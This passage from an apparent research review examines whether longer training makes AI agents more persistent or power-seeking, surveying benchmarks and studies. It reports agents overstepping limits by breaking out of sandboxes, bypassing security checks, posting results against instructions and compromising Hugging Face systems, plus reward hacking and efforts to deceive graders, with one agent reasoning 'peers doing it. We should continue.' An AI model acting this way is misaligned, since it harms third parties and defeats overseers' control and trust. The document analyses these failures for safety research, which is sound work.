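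According to a summary of Cursor's post on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the trained summaries caused half as many errors as those from an elaborate prompt and used a fifth of the tokens. An early version of Composer 2 worked for 170 turns to compile the video game Doom for an unusual processor, and condensed more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 on several occasions. This is good evidence that training can improve a model's notes to itself. It is weaker evidence about whether the model has become more inclined to plan, because Cursor built the summarizing into the process.

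*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 followed the same published recipe as Composer 2. Cursor took the open model Kimi 2.5, trained it further on code, and then applied reinforcement learning with tools that matched those in its product. Cursor hasn't disclosed the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data, so outsiders can't tell how much of Composer's behavior on long tasks came from imitation and how much from reward. *KLong* gives separate results for the two.

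### KLong

The task comes from PaperBench, a test in which an agent reads a research paper and writes code to reproduce it, without access to the paper's original code. A second language model grades the code against a detailed list of requirements. An attempt can earn partial credit, so the reward is less sparse than a single pass or fail.

Liu and colleagues first collected thousands of long transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did such tasks, and kept the better ones for their model to imitate. The transcripts were too long for the model's context, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the turns spent reading the paper at the start of each piece. For example, if 200 turns fit and neighboring pieces share 50, a 700-turn transcript becomes five pieces, covering turns 1–200, 151–350, 301–500, 451–650 and 601–700. When the model learns to imitate turn 640,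 its context contains the paper and the recent work but not the turns in between.

Reinforcement learning came next, with time limits of two, four and then six hours. The researchers split these attempts into pieces too, and compared each piece's score with the average over all pieces of all attempts at the same task. Each piece has its own score in their formula, but they don't make clear whether the judge graded the final code or the code as it stood when the piece ended. If the judge graded the final code, the credit horizon could be as long as six hours. Otherwise it was only as long as one piece, and preparation that helped much later would have received little credit.

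| Stage of training | Average score on 20 papers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6 |
| After imitating the split transcripts | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement and also lengthened the average run from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. The model was therefore already working for almost nine hours in tests before reinforcement learning began, longer than any reinforcement learning episode lasted. Much of the finished agent's persistence came from copying Claude rather than from the reward. Some may also have come from the software, because Liu and colleagues disabled the command for ending the task during the early part of an attempt.

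Scores rose with each longer limit, and Liu and colleagues think longer episodes helped the agent handle delayed rewards. But the agent had also received more training by each later stage. The paper reports no copy of the agent that trained for just as long with the limit fixed at two hours, so the longer limits may not have caused the gain.

There is little sign that the reinforcement learning taught a general habit of persisting. After it, the model fixed 314 of 500 bugs on SWE-bench Verified, up from 304, and solved 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. In 22 machine learning competitions, the model beat the median entrant in five before the training and six after.

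### METR's time horizon

Training episodes and METR's time horizons both grew quickly in 2026, but the horizons are based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to each model's success rate against the measured or estimated human time for each task. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean the model ever worked for eight hours.

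METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of what came before. A thousand separate one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task by its definition. Tasks like debugging contain the surprises Soares had in mind, although METR scores only whether the agent succeeds.

METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on reporting by The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about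 a tenfold increase each year. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for the uncertainty is that few long tasks have measured human times. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most human times in the newest set are also estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version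 of the analysis.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't raise its difficulty for AI by a consistent amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty therefore rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time.

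The trend also describes work that a program can check. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and Faisal reports that METR staff judged none of the evaluations good enough.

### Longer runs from fewer mistakes

A rising time horizon might seem to show that models pursue goals more strongly, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* offers a simpler explanation. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is

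H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can complete. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes its longest tasks about ten times as long, even though progress on a test of single steps would seem to be leveling off. A tenfold yearly increase in horizon would need only a tenfold yearly fall in the error rate.

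In the paper's main experiment, the model doesn't have to plan what to do next or work around obstacles. It gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many common words. On every turn it gets words to look up and has to add their numbers to a running total. Larger models still kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. A model can therefore become much better at long tasks by executing them more accurately, without getting better at planning.

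Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the history. The more mistakes a model's earlier turns contained, the more likely it was to make another. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering largely did. A model whose earlier errors no longer lead to new ones will therefore last longer on a task without any change in its goals. A summary that leaves out earlier errors might help for the same reason.

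METR's data suggest that random slips aren't the whole explanation either. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result all six times. GPT-5's success evidently depended heavily on what the task required, not just on how many chances it had to slip.

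The calculation also assumes that any mistake makes the task fail. Suppose instead that a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of them. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, so it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. A second model that makes mistakes on 0.1% of steps and never fixes them has the same horizon. The first model is more persistent, because it has learned to recover from setbacks rather than avoid them. The two would behave differently at an obstacle that careful work can't prevent, such as a denied request for access.

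## Summer 2026: persistence failures in OpenAI's long-running models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes a model that the company had designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out.

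### A result posted against instructions

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Under the contest's rules, however, entrants submit results on GitHub, a public site for code, and the model followed those rules instead. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the result publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries.

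OpenAI says earlier models gave up on the GitHub part because they found no way through the sandbox. This suggests that they had also followed the wrong instruction, and that the new model differed in what it did when the sandbox blocked it. OpenAI calls the earlier models less persistent but doesn't report how long they tried, so they may have stopped sooner or been worse at finding weaknesses.

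In another case, the model noticed that other systems had private solutions to the problem it was working on and tried to get them. When a security check stopped it, it worked around the check and said so openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. The model apparently treated a deliberate barrier much as it would treat a technical fault. Soares's warning about shutdown depends on models treating the two alike, although the barrier here was software rather than a person asking the model to stop.

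OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long attempts, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks.

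### The Hugging Face incident

By the time OpenAI published that post, a much more serious failure had occurred in evaluations without such monitoring. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, without any human directing them to do so, agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

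OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behavior. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model", and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't say in its August post whether the internal model was the one that entered the speedrun.

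### Tasks with no solution

OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a previously unsolved task as a solved one.

Many of these tasks probably had no proper solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's share of unsolved tasks is lower, perhaps because its grader accepted any correct flag and models had sometimes found one another way. The agent that started the main message board had first concluded that its assigned flaw couldn't expose the flag.

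Agents with larger allowances of reasoning tokens were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had given some of them far more than its products allow, and many ran for several days. The effect of task difficulty is therefore hard to separate from the effect of time, because an agent stops when it solves its task but can keep working on an impossible one until its allowance runs out, which gives it longer to find the board.

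### A mistaken belief about the grader

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into the target programs. Submitting one would have earned a full score. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that a second check would reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the days the agents spent looking for ways to deceive it did not raise their score.

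This was over-persistence in every sense used here. Many of the tasks were impossible, the agents did not have permission to use the methods they turned to, and they could have stopped earlier without lowering their score.

### Agents that influenced one another

One agent paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

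Some agents gave up their own chance of success by running experiments that could crash their own attempt, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for others that had little of their allowance left, or that had already seen their flag and so expected to fail the imagined check. One agent wrote that it should not throw away its remaining allowance, then decided that the benefit to others was greater. Pursuit of its own task doesn't explain that choice. METR notes that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which may have carried over to instructions from strangers.

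### What training had rewarded

OpenAI also looked back at the models' training, and its technical report describes several tasks that were accidentally impossible. In May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files, but it had no internet access. It searched for a solution for a long time and tried to get onto the internet. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time, and earned the reward.

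Agents also cheated on tasks that weren't obviously impossible. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it, and earned the reward. In a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication also became more common.

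OpenAI hasn't published its update formula, but the group comparison used for R1-Zero shows why training on impossible tasks is harmful. If every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing, even from an attempt that stopped early and explained why. If one attempt cheats and the grader accepts it, the update reinforces the cheating and discourages all the other attempts, including the one that stopped honestly.

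The attempt has to be long enough for the model to find the cheat, but the effect doesn't otherwise depend on length. A short, impossible task with an easy cheat would have the same effect.

OpenAI plans to use more graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. An honest attempt could then receive as much reward as a successful one. The reward has to depend on the model being correct, because a model rewarded for every refusal could refuse everything. OpenAI's training, unlike the AppWorld training, included unsolvable tasks, but at least some of its graders rewarded the wrong response to them.

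### Where the two investigations differ

OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack mainly to agents looking for solutions online. METR thinks most agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 joined mainly for this reason, and about 30 joined mainly to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

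The two accounts differ less than they first appear to. OpenAI also wrote in its August post that agents kept going after they had the flag because of their beliefs about the grader, and 89 of METR's 100 agents showed some interest in solutions or other agents' records. METR's counts are also uncertain, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to classify the transcripts and didn't have time to check the results in detail. Still, the two accounts lead to different predictions. If agents were after solutions, removing the solutions from the internet should have taken away most of the reason for the attack. If they wanted to deceive the scorer, telling them that OpenAI checked only the flag would have ended the attack, though they would then have submitted flags they hadn't earned.

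OpenAI and METR also disagree about how much ethical reasoning restrained the agents. OpenAI highlights agents that refused to take part and one that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. METR found the same veto but concluded that ethical concerns very rarely limited what agents did. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to. METR's conclusion seems better supported, given how many agents took part.

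Only OpenAI investigated training, so the claim that training rewarded improper shortcuts comes from the company alone, although it had little incentive to invent it. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behavior arose. The METR team also couldn't run the internal model, and OpenAI removed some details about the model's training from METR's report.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic and for including almost none of the models' own reasoning in the technical report. In that report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by an unusual combination of events. OpenAI later explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem, then came to see it as a case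 of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

### Competing explanations

Several causes could have produced this behavior, and each would lead one to expect something different:

| Main cause | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The same agents stay within bounds on tasks they can solve |
| Greater capability | Earlier models try for just as long but find no way through |
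| Reduced safeguards | The same model behaves much better with the prompts and monitoring used in products |
| Reward hacking | Agents also cheat on short tasks, and stop when they see that cheating can't raise the score |
| Forgotten instructions | Repeating the rules partway through prevents most violations |
| Learned persistence | An equally capable model without this training gives up sooner on the same tasks |

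Impossible tasks helped trigger the Hugging Face incident, but they don't explain why agents responded by breaking out, since an agent can report that a task is impossible. The library example also suggests that agents cheated even when a proper solution may have existed.

Greater capability must be part of the explanation, since a less skilled model couldn't have got through the same defenses however long it tried. But OpenAI says that earlier models stopped at such obstacles and returned to the user, so the models also differed in what they attempted. Counting each model's further attempts after the first block would separate persistence from capability better than counting successful escapes.

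Reduced safeguards had a large effect. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym tasks, and found that using its products' prompt and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had already withdrawn the internal model, even from its own researchers, so this test presumably used a different one. The test shows that clear instructions and suitable software can suppress the behavior, but not where the tendency came from.

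Reward hacking is consistent with the agents' constant attention to the grader and the rise in cheating during training. It doesn't require long episodes, and most of the cheating OpenAI sees is simple, such as finding an answer on a public website. In this incident, though, long runs gave agents time to pursue much more elaborate schemes. Reward hacking is a weaker explanation for why some agents sacrificed their own attempts, unless they had also learned to value the group's success.

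A less obvious possibility is that the models forget their restrictions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long attempts, and that training one to remember them kept its behavior aligned for longer. A model could therefore break more rules on longer tasks without pursuing its goal any more strongly, if it remembered the goal but forgot the restrictions. Outcome rewards could encourage this, because forgetting the task lowers the score, while forgetting a rule that the grader doesn't check does not. Singh's small model similarly stopped keeping to its time budget when overrunning had no effect on its reward.

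The improvement from memory training is good evidence because OpenAI changed the training and saw an effect, but OpenAI gives no figures, and the training may have made the model give instructions more weight as well as remember them better. Forgetting could explain why the speedrun model didn't follow the instruction about Slack, though the model could also have remembered the instruction and given the contest's rules priority.

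Forgetting explains much less of the Hugging Face incident. METR found that agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, gives the simplest version of the learned-persistence explanation: OpenAI trained a model to keep trying when something seems impossible, then accidentally gave it impossible tasks. OpenAI's comparison with earlier models supports this. It is unclear whether the internal model's 95% share of the agents involved does too, because METR gives no breakdown by model of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. If 95% of those also ran on the internal model, its agents were no more likely to join than those running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

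The internal model had also trained while agents were using an earlier message board and had unintended internet access, so it may have learned these specific tricks as well as a general habit of persisting. The behavior doesn't seem unique to this model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had disclosed similar cases of agents escaping sandboxes to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

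Even if training made these models more persistent, the length of the training episodes may not have been the cause. OpenAI's two posts don't give that length or compare either model with a copy trained on shorter tasks. Such a copy would need the same mix of impossible tasks and the same faulty graders, since those could teach a model to push past limits in episodes of any length. It would also have to be allowed to run as long in the test, because a longer run gives any model more chances to go wrong.

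## 2025 and 2026: tests of whether longer training makes models more persistent or power-seeking

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) compared copies of a small coding agent trained on longer and shorter records of the same work, although the copies learned by imitation instead of reinforcement. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for power-seeking at different stages of training, measured how hard models try, or asked whether models' failures on long tasks serve any consistent goal.

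### The same transcripts, cut at four lengths

Dang and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate 59,407 transcripts in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked through tasks by typing commands into a terminal. One copy saw only the first 4,096 tokens of each transcript, and the others saw roughly the first 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000. The training settings were otherwise the same. Each copy then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems.

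| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes in which an error occurred | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Successes with no error | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Hours of training | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

The number of successful attempts varied by less than 3 between repeated evaluations, so the rise from 4K to 12K is well beyond noise. The 12K and 16K copies had about the same number of successes. Dang and colleagues interpret the results as a shift in persistence, in which the 4K copy stops too early, the 12K copy recovers productively, and the 16K copy continues too long.

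The best evidence for the early part of this shift comes from a task to modernize an old Fortran program. The program has to fail to build before anyone can repair it, so every success is a recovery. The four copies succeeded in 2, 3, 3 and 7 of eight attempts each. On another task, involving a faulty web scraper, the 4K copy sometimes saw the bug and dismissed it as acceptable behavior. The 16K copy recovered from an error in four of its five successes, once after revising its diagnosis for 22 turns.

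The totals are weaker evidence, because recoveries increased no faster than successes overall. Successes that included an error rose from 61 at 4K to 83 at 16K, but their share of all successes went from 78% to 75%. When the researchers classified successes on 36 tasks by hand, using a stricter definition of recovery, the share rose slightly, from 39% to 44%. They caution that this ratio alone doesn't show persistence, because some tasks produce errors whatever the agent does.

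The evidence for over-persistence at 16K is even weaker. Successful runs averaged 12.7 turns at 16K, up from 10.8 at 12K, but the 12K copy had the shortest successful runs of all four, so run length doesn't rise steadily with transcript length. The 16K copy did over-persist in some failed attempts at the web scraper, where it wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, and kept making corrections until the script broke.

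The paper's two main examples don't fit the pattern well either. The 8K, 12K and 16K copies succeeded 8, 3 and 5 times on the web scraper task, and 5, 1 and 3 times on a task using the text editor Vim. The supposedly well-balanced 12K copy did worse than the 16K copy on both. The 4K copy, which supposedly gives up early, took the most turns on the Vim task, averaging 28 per run compared with 23 for the 16K copy.

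Longer cutoffs also gave the model more text to learn from, which is why training took five times as long at 16K as at 4K. A short cutoff removes the later part of a long transcript, including the teacher's final checks and its decision to stop, so the copy trained at 4K had less practice at many things besides recovering from errors.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the finished 8K copy again at 16K, using all the suitable longer transcripts. It then succeeded 123 times, compared with 110 for the copy trained at 16K from the start. The plateau at 16K may therefore reflect the training schedule more than a limit on useful length. But the retrained copy also received two extra passes through the longer transcripts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

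This training did not reward the agent for finishing a task. Later parts of the transcripts contain more of the teacher's recoveries, and a model can learn to recover by imitating them. A reward at the end of a long episode might or might not favor the same habits. The design would suit a reinforcement learning study if researchers gave every copy of the model the same amount of training.

### More reinforcement learning on single answers

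Power-seeking needs a different test, because an agent can persist with a broken script without seeking anything that would help it in other tasks. In 2025, He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 written scenarios give a model chances to avoid being switched off, hack computers, copy itself, hide misbehavior, pretend to share its developers' aims, or deceive people.

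In one scenario, an AI manages three people on a five-day project, and one falls ill on the first day. The prompt includes a warning that the boss will be angry about any delay and may replace the AI, and a request for the day's report. Another language model scores the reply from 0 to 1 for signs of the unwanted behavior. The instrumental rate is the share of replies that score at least 0.5. It measures only what a model writes in one reply to a suggestive prompt. The model has no actual team to manage and takes no actions.

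Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these scenarios to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think that its developers had saved throughout training and released. The developers trained the model first to imitate worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally with reinforcement learning. The table shows five of these versions. GPT-4o gave the scores, and the last column shows how often Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with it.

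| Version | Instrumental rate | 95% interval | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference pairs | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

There is little evidence that early reinforcement learning raised the rate. The paper's summary describes a rise from 25% to 46% and then a fall to 12%, but the rate was already 38% when reinforcement learning began. From then until step 450, it moved between 34% and 46% with no clear trend, and its lowest point in that period came just before the peak. The 46% peak is only six scenarios above the 38% starting point, and the two judges disagreed about 34 of the 76 replies.

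The later fall is better supported. The number of replies counted as instrumental fell from 29 to 9 between the start and end of reinforcement learning. Alparslan and colleagues' main significance test compared the final model with the version after imitation, which had 19. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for two versions of this test, and the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the tests described in the body look only for a decrease, which makes a low p-value easier to get. Thirteen scenarios stopped producing instrumental replies and three started to. A two-sided sign test, which is simpler, would give a similar p-value of about 0.02 for that split.

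The figure for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% after imitation training to 22.4% at the end of training. Alparslan and colleagues did not test any versions in between.

The fall could partly be an artifact of the test, which limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, the reasoning models' responses during reinforcement learning could run to about 32,000 tokens and averaged more than 10,000. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses also grew longer during training. If a later version was still reasoning when it reached the limit, the judge saw only the start of its reasoning, not the plan it settled on. A judge would find less to object to in such a reply, and two judges would more easily agree that it was harmless.

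This would bias the comparison only if the limit cut off later versions more often than earlier ones. The 10,000-token average also comes largely from math, code and other training problems, and the model may have needed far fewer tokens to write a project report. Alparslan and colleagues don't mention the limit among the weaknesses of their study. Counting how many of each version's replies reached the limit would help show whether it biased the comparison, as would repeating the test with the 32,768 tokens the developers allowed in their own evaluations.

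Even if the fall is real, it is weak evidence about long tasks. The study varied how much reinforcement learning the model had received, but every training episode consisted of one response to one prompt. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct math and code give a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown, which seems right. An agent with hours to work and control of a computer has more opportunities to benefit from seeking resources and avoiding shutdown.

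They also suggest that training may have limited such behavior by keeping the model close to an earlier version of itself. That explanation doesn't fit this model well, because *Olmo 3* reports that the developers left out the usual penalty for drifting from that version. A likelier influence is the ordinary chat that made up about a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts. Another language model scored the replies to those prompts, and it might well have given low scores to replies that schemed against the user.

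### How hard a model tries

Dang and colleagues mostly counted successes, which depend on both ability and effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and abilities for a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

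The full-use score estimates how well the model would do if it applied all its relevant abilities. The researchers calculate it by testing each part of the task separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and each measurement is off by about 10%, but the model can measure a block as often as it likes. In a separate test, the model only has to find the height of a single block, which shows how accurately it can measure.

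Suppose a model would build towers averaging 15 centimeters by choosing blocks at random and 17 centimeters by making full use of its measuring ability. If its towers actually average 16.5 centimeters, it has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimeters available, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance slightly, but it remained well below the estimate of what the model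 could do with full use of its abilities.

Another test measured persistence directly. A model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness scores tended to build higher towers after the collapse. This suggests that, at least among these models, making full use of their abilities is related to continuing after a setback.

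A low score doesn't always mean that a model pursues its goals weakly. It might take fewer measurements because its developers trained it to keep its answers short. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions. Comparing the eight finished models can't show what made some more goal-directed, since they differ in size, data and almost everything else about their training. But applying the measure to Dang and colleagues' four copies could show whether longer transcripts made the agent try harder or only made it more able.

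*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent that has to reach a target square on grids of different sizes, with different numbers of obstacles. The paper assesses the agent's moves and also probes its internal representations. This could help to distinguish an agent that keeps track of its goal from one that has only learned moves that usually work. However, larger grids lengthen the test without changing the training.

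### Whether a model keeps to its goal

A persistent agent has to keep track of its goal as well as try hard. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how far agents drift from their goal when running a simulated investment fund. The fund's instructions might tell the agent to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies under normal conditions, but only 60% when something pulls it towards another goal, its drift score is 0.2.

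In their most relevant test, the agent must first maximize profit as an instrumental subgoal, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reaches a set size. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase, up to 64 trading quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models were more likely to keep old high-emission stocks than to buy new ones.

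Follow-up experiments suggest that the agent was copying the pattern of its earlier behavior, rather than coming to want money for its own sake. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, drift was much lower for almost every model, so distance from the original instructions explains little. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased as those replies accumulated. Arike and colleagues call the evidence for copying only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

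Newer models drift less when they start from a clean history. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same fund and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other recent models they tested, even when messages pushed them towards another goal. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, several continued in the wrong direction.

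In one test, fewer models consistently returned to the right goal when they inherited a longer history. GPT-4o mini spent either 16 or 32 steps on a temporary goal and 10 more steps on its own before a newer model took over. After 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. After 32, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

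Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in a model's instructions after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal when it answered without extended reasoning, but usually switched when it reasoned first. Ignoring the new instructions looks like stubbornness, even if the model is only continuing a pattern. Menon and colleagues point out that resistance to drift is also a risk, because an agent that holds firmly to a goal may be harder to correct.

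These tests lengthen the history a model reads without changing its training, so the improvement between 2025 and 2026 could come from training on longer tasks, better training in following instructions, or larger models.

### Whether long attempts fail consistently

Arguments about power-seeking usually assume that a misaligned model would pursue the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models on long tasks fail in that way or fail erratically. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellows program. They ran the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the model's error into two parts:

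error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that picks the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose errors all come from inconsistency.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science, general-knowledge and AI safety questions, and on software bugs. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

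The link between longer reasoning and incoherence doesn't show that length is the cause. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Models probably reason for longer when an attempt is already going badly, which would make the extra length partly a symptom of confusion. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may help because they give a model more chance to correct mistakes.

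They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Incoherence rose as the models took more steps. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably. Variance tends to accumulate over a long run unless something corrects it. Long training episodes might therefore make long runs more coherent if they teach models to recover from mistakes, but the study didn't compare models by training episode length.

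The measure also says less about goals than the researchers' conclusions suggest. On software bugs, they compare the tests an attempt passes with a perfect result. For a single test that the model passes with probability p, the parts work out as follows:

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error-incoherence = p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p

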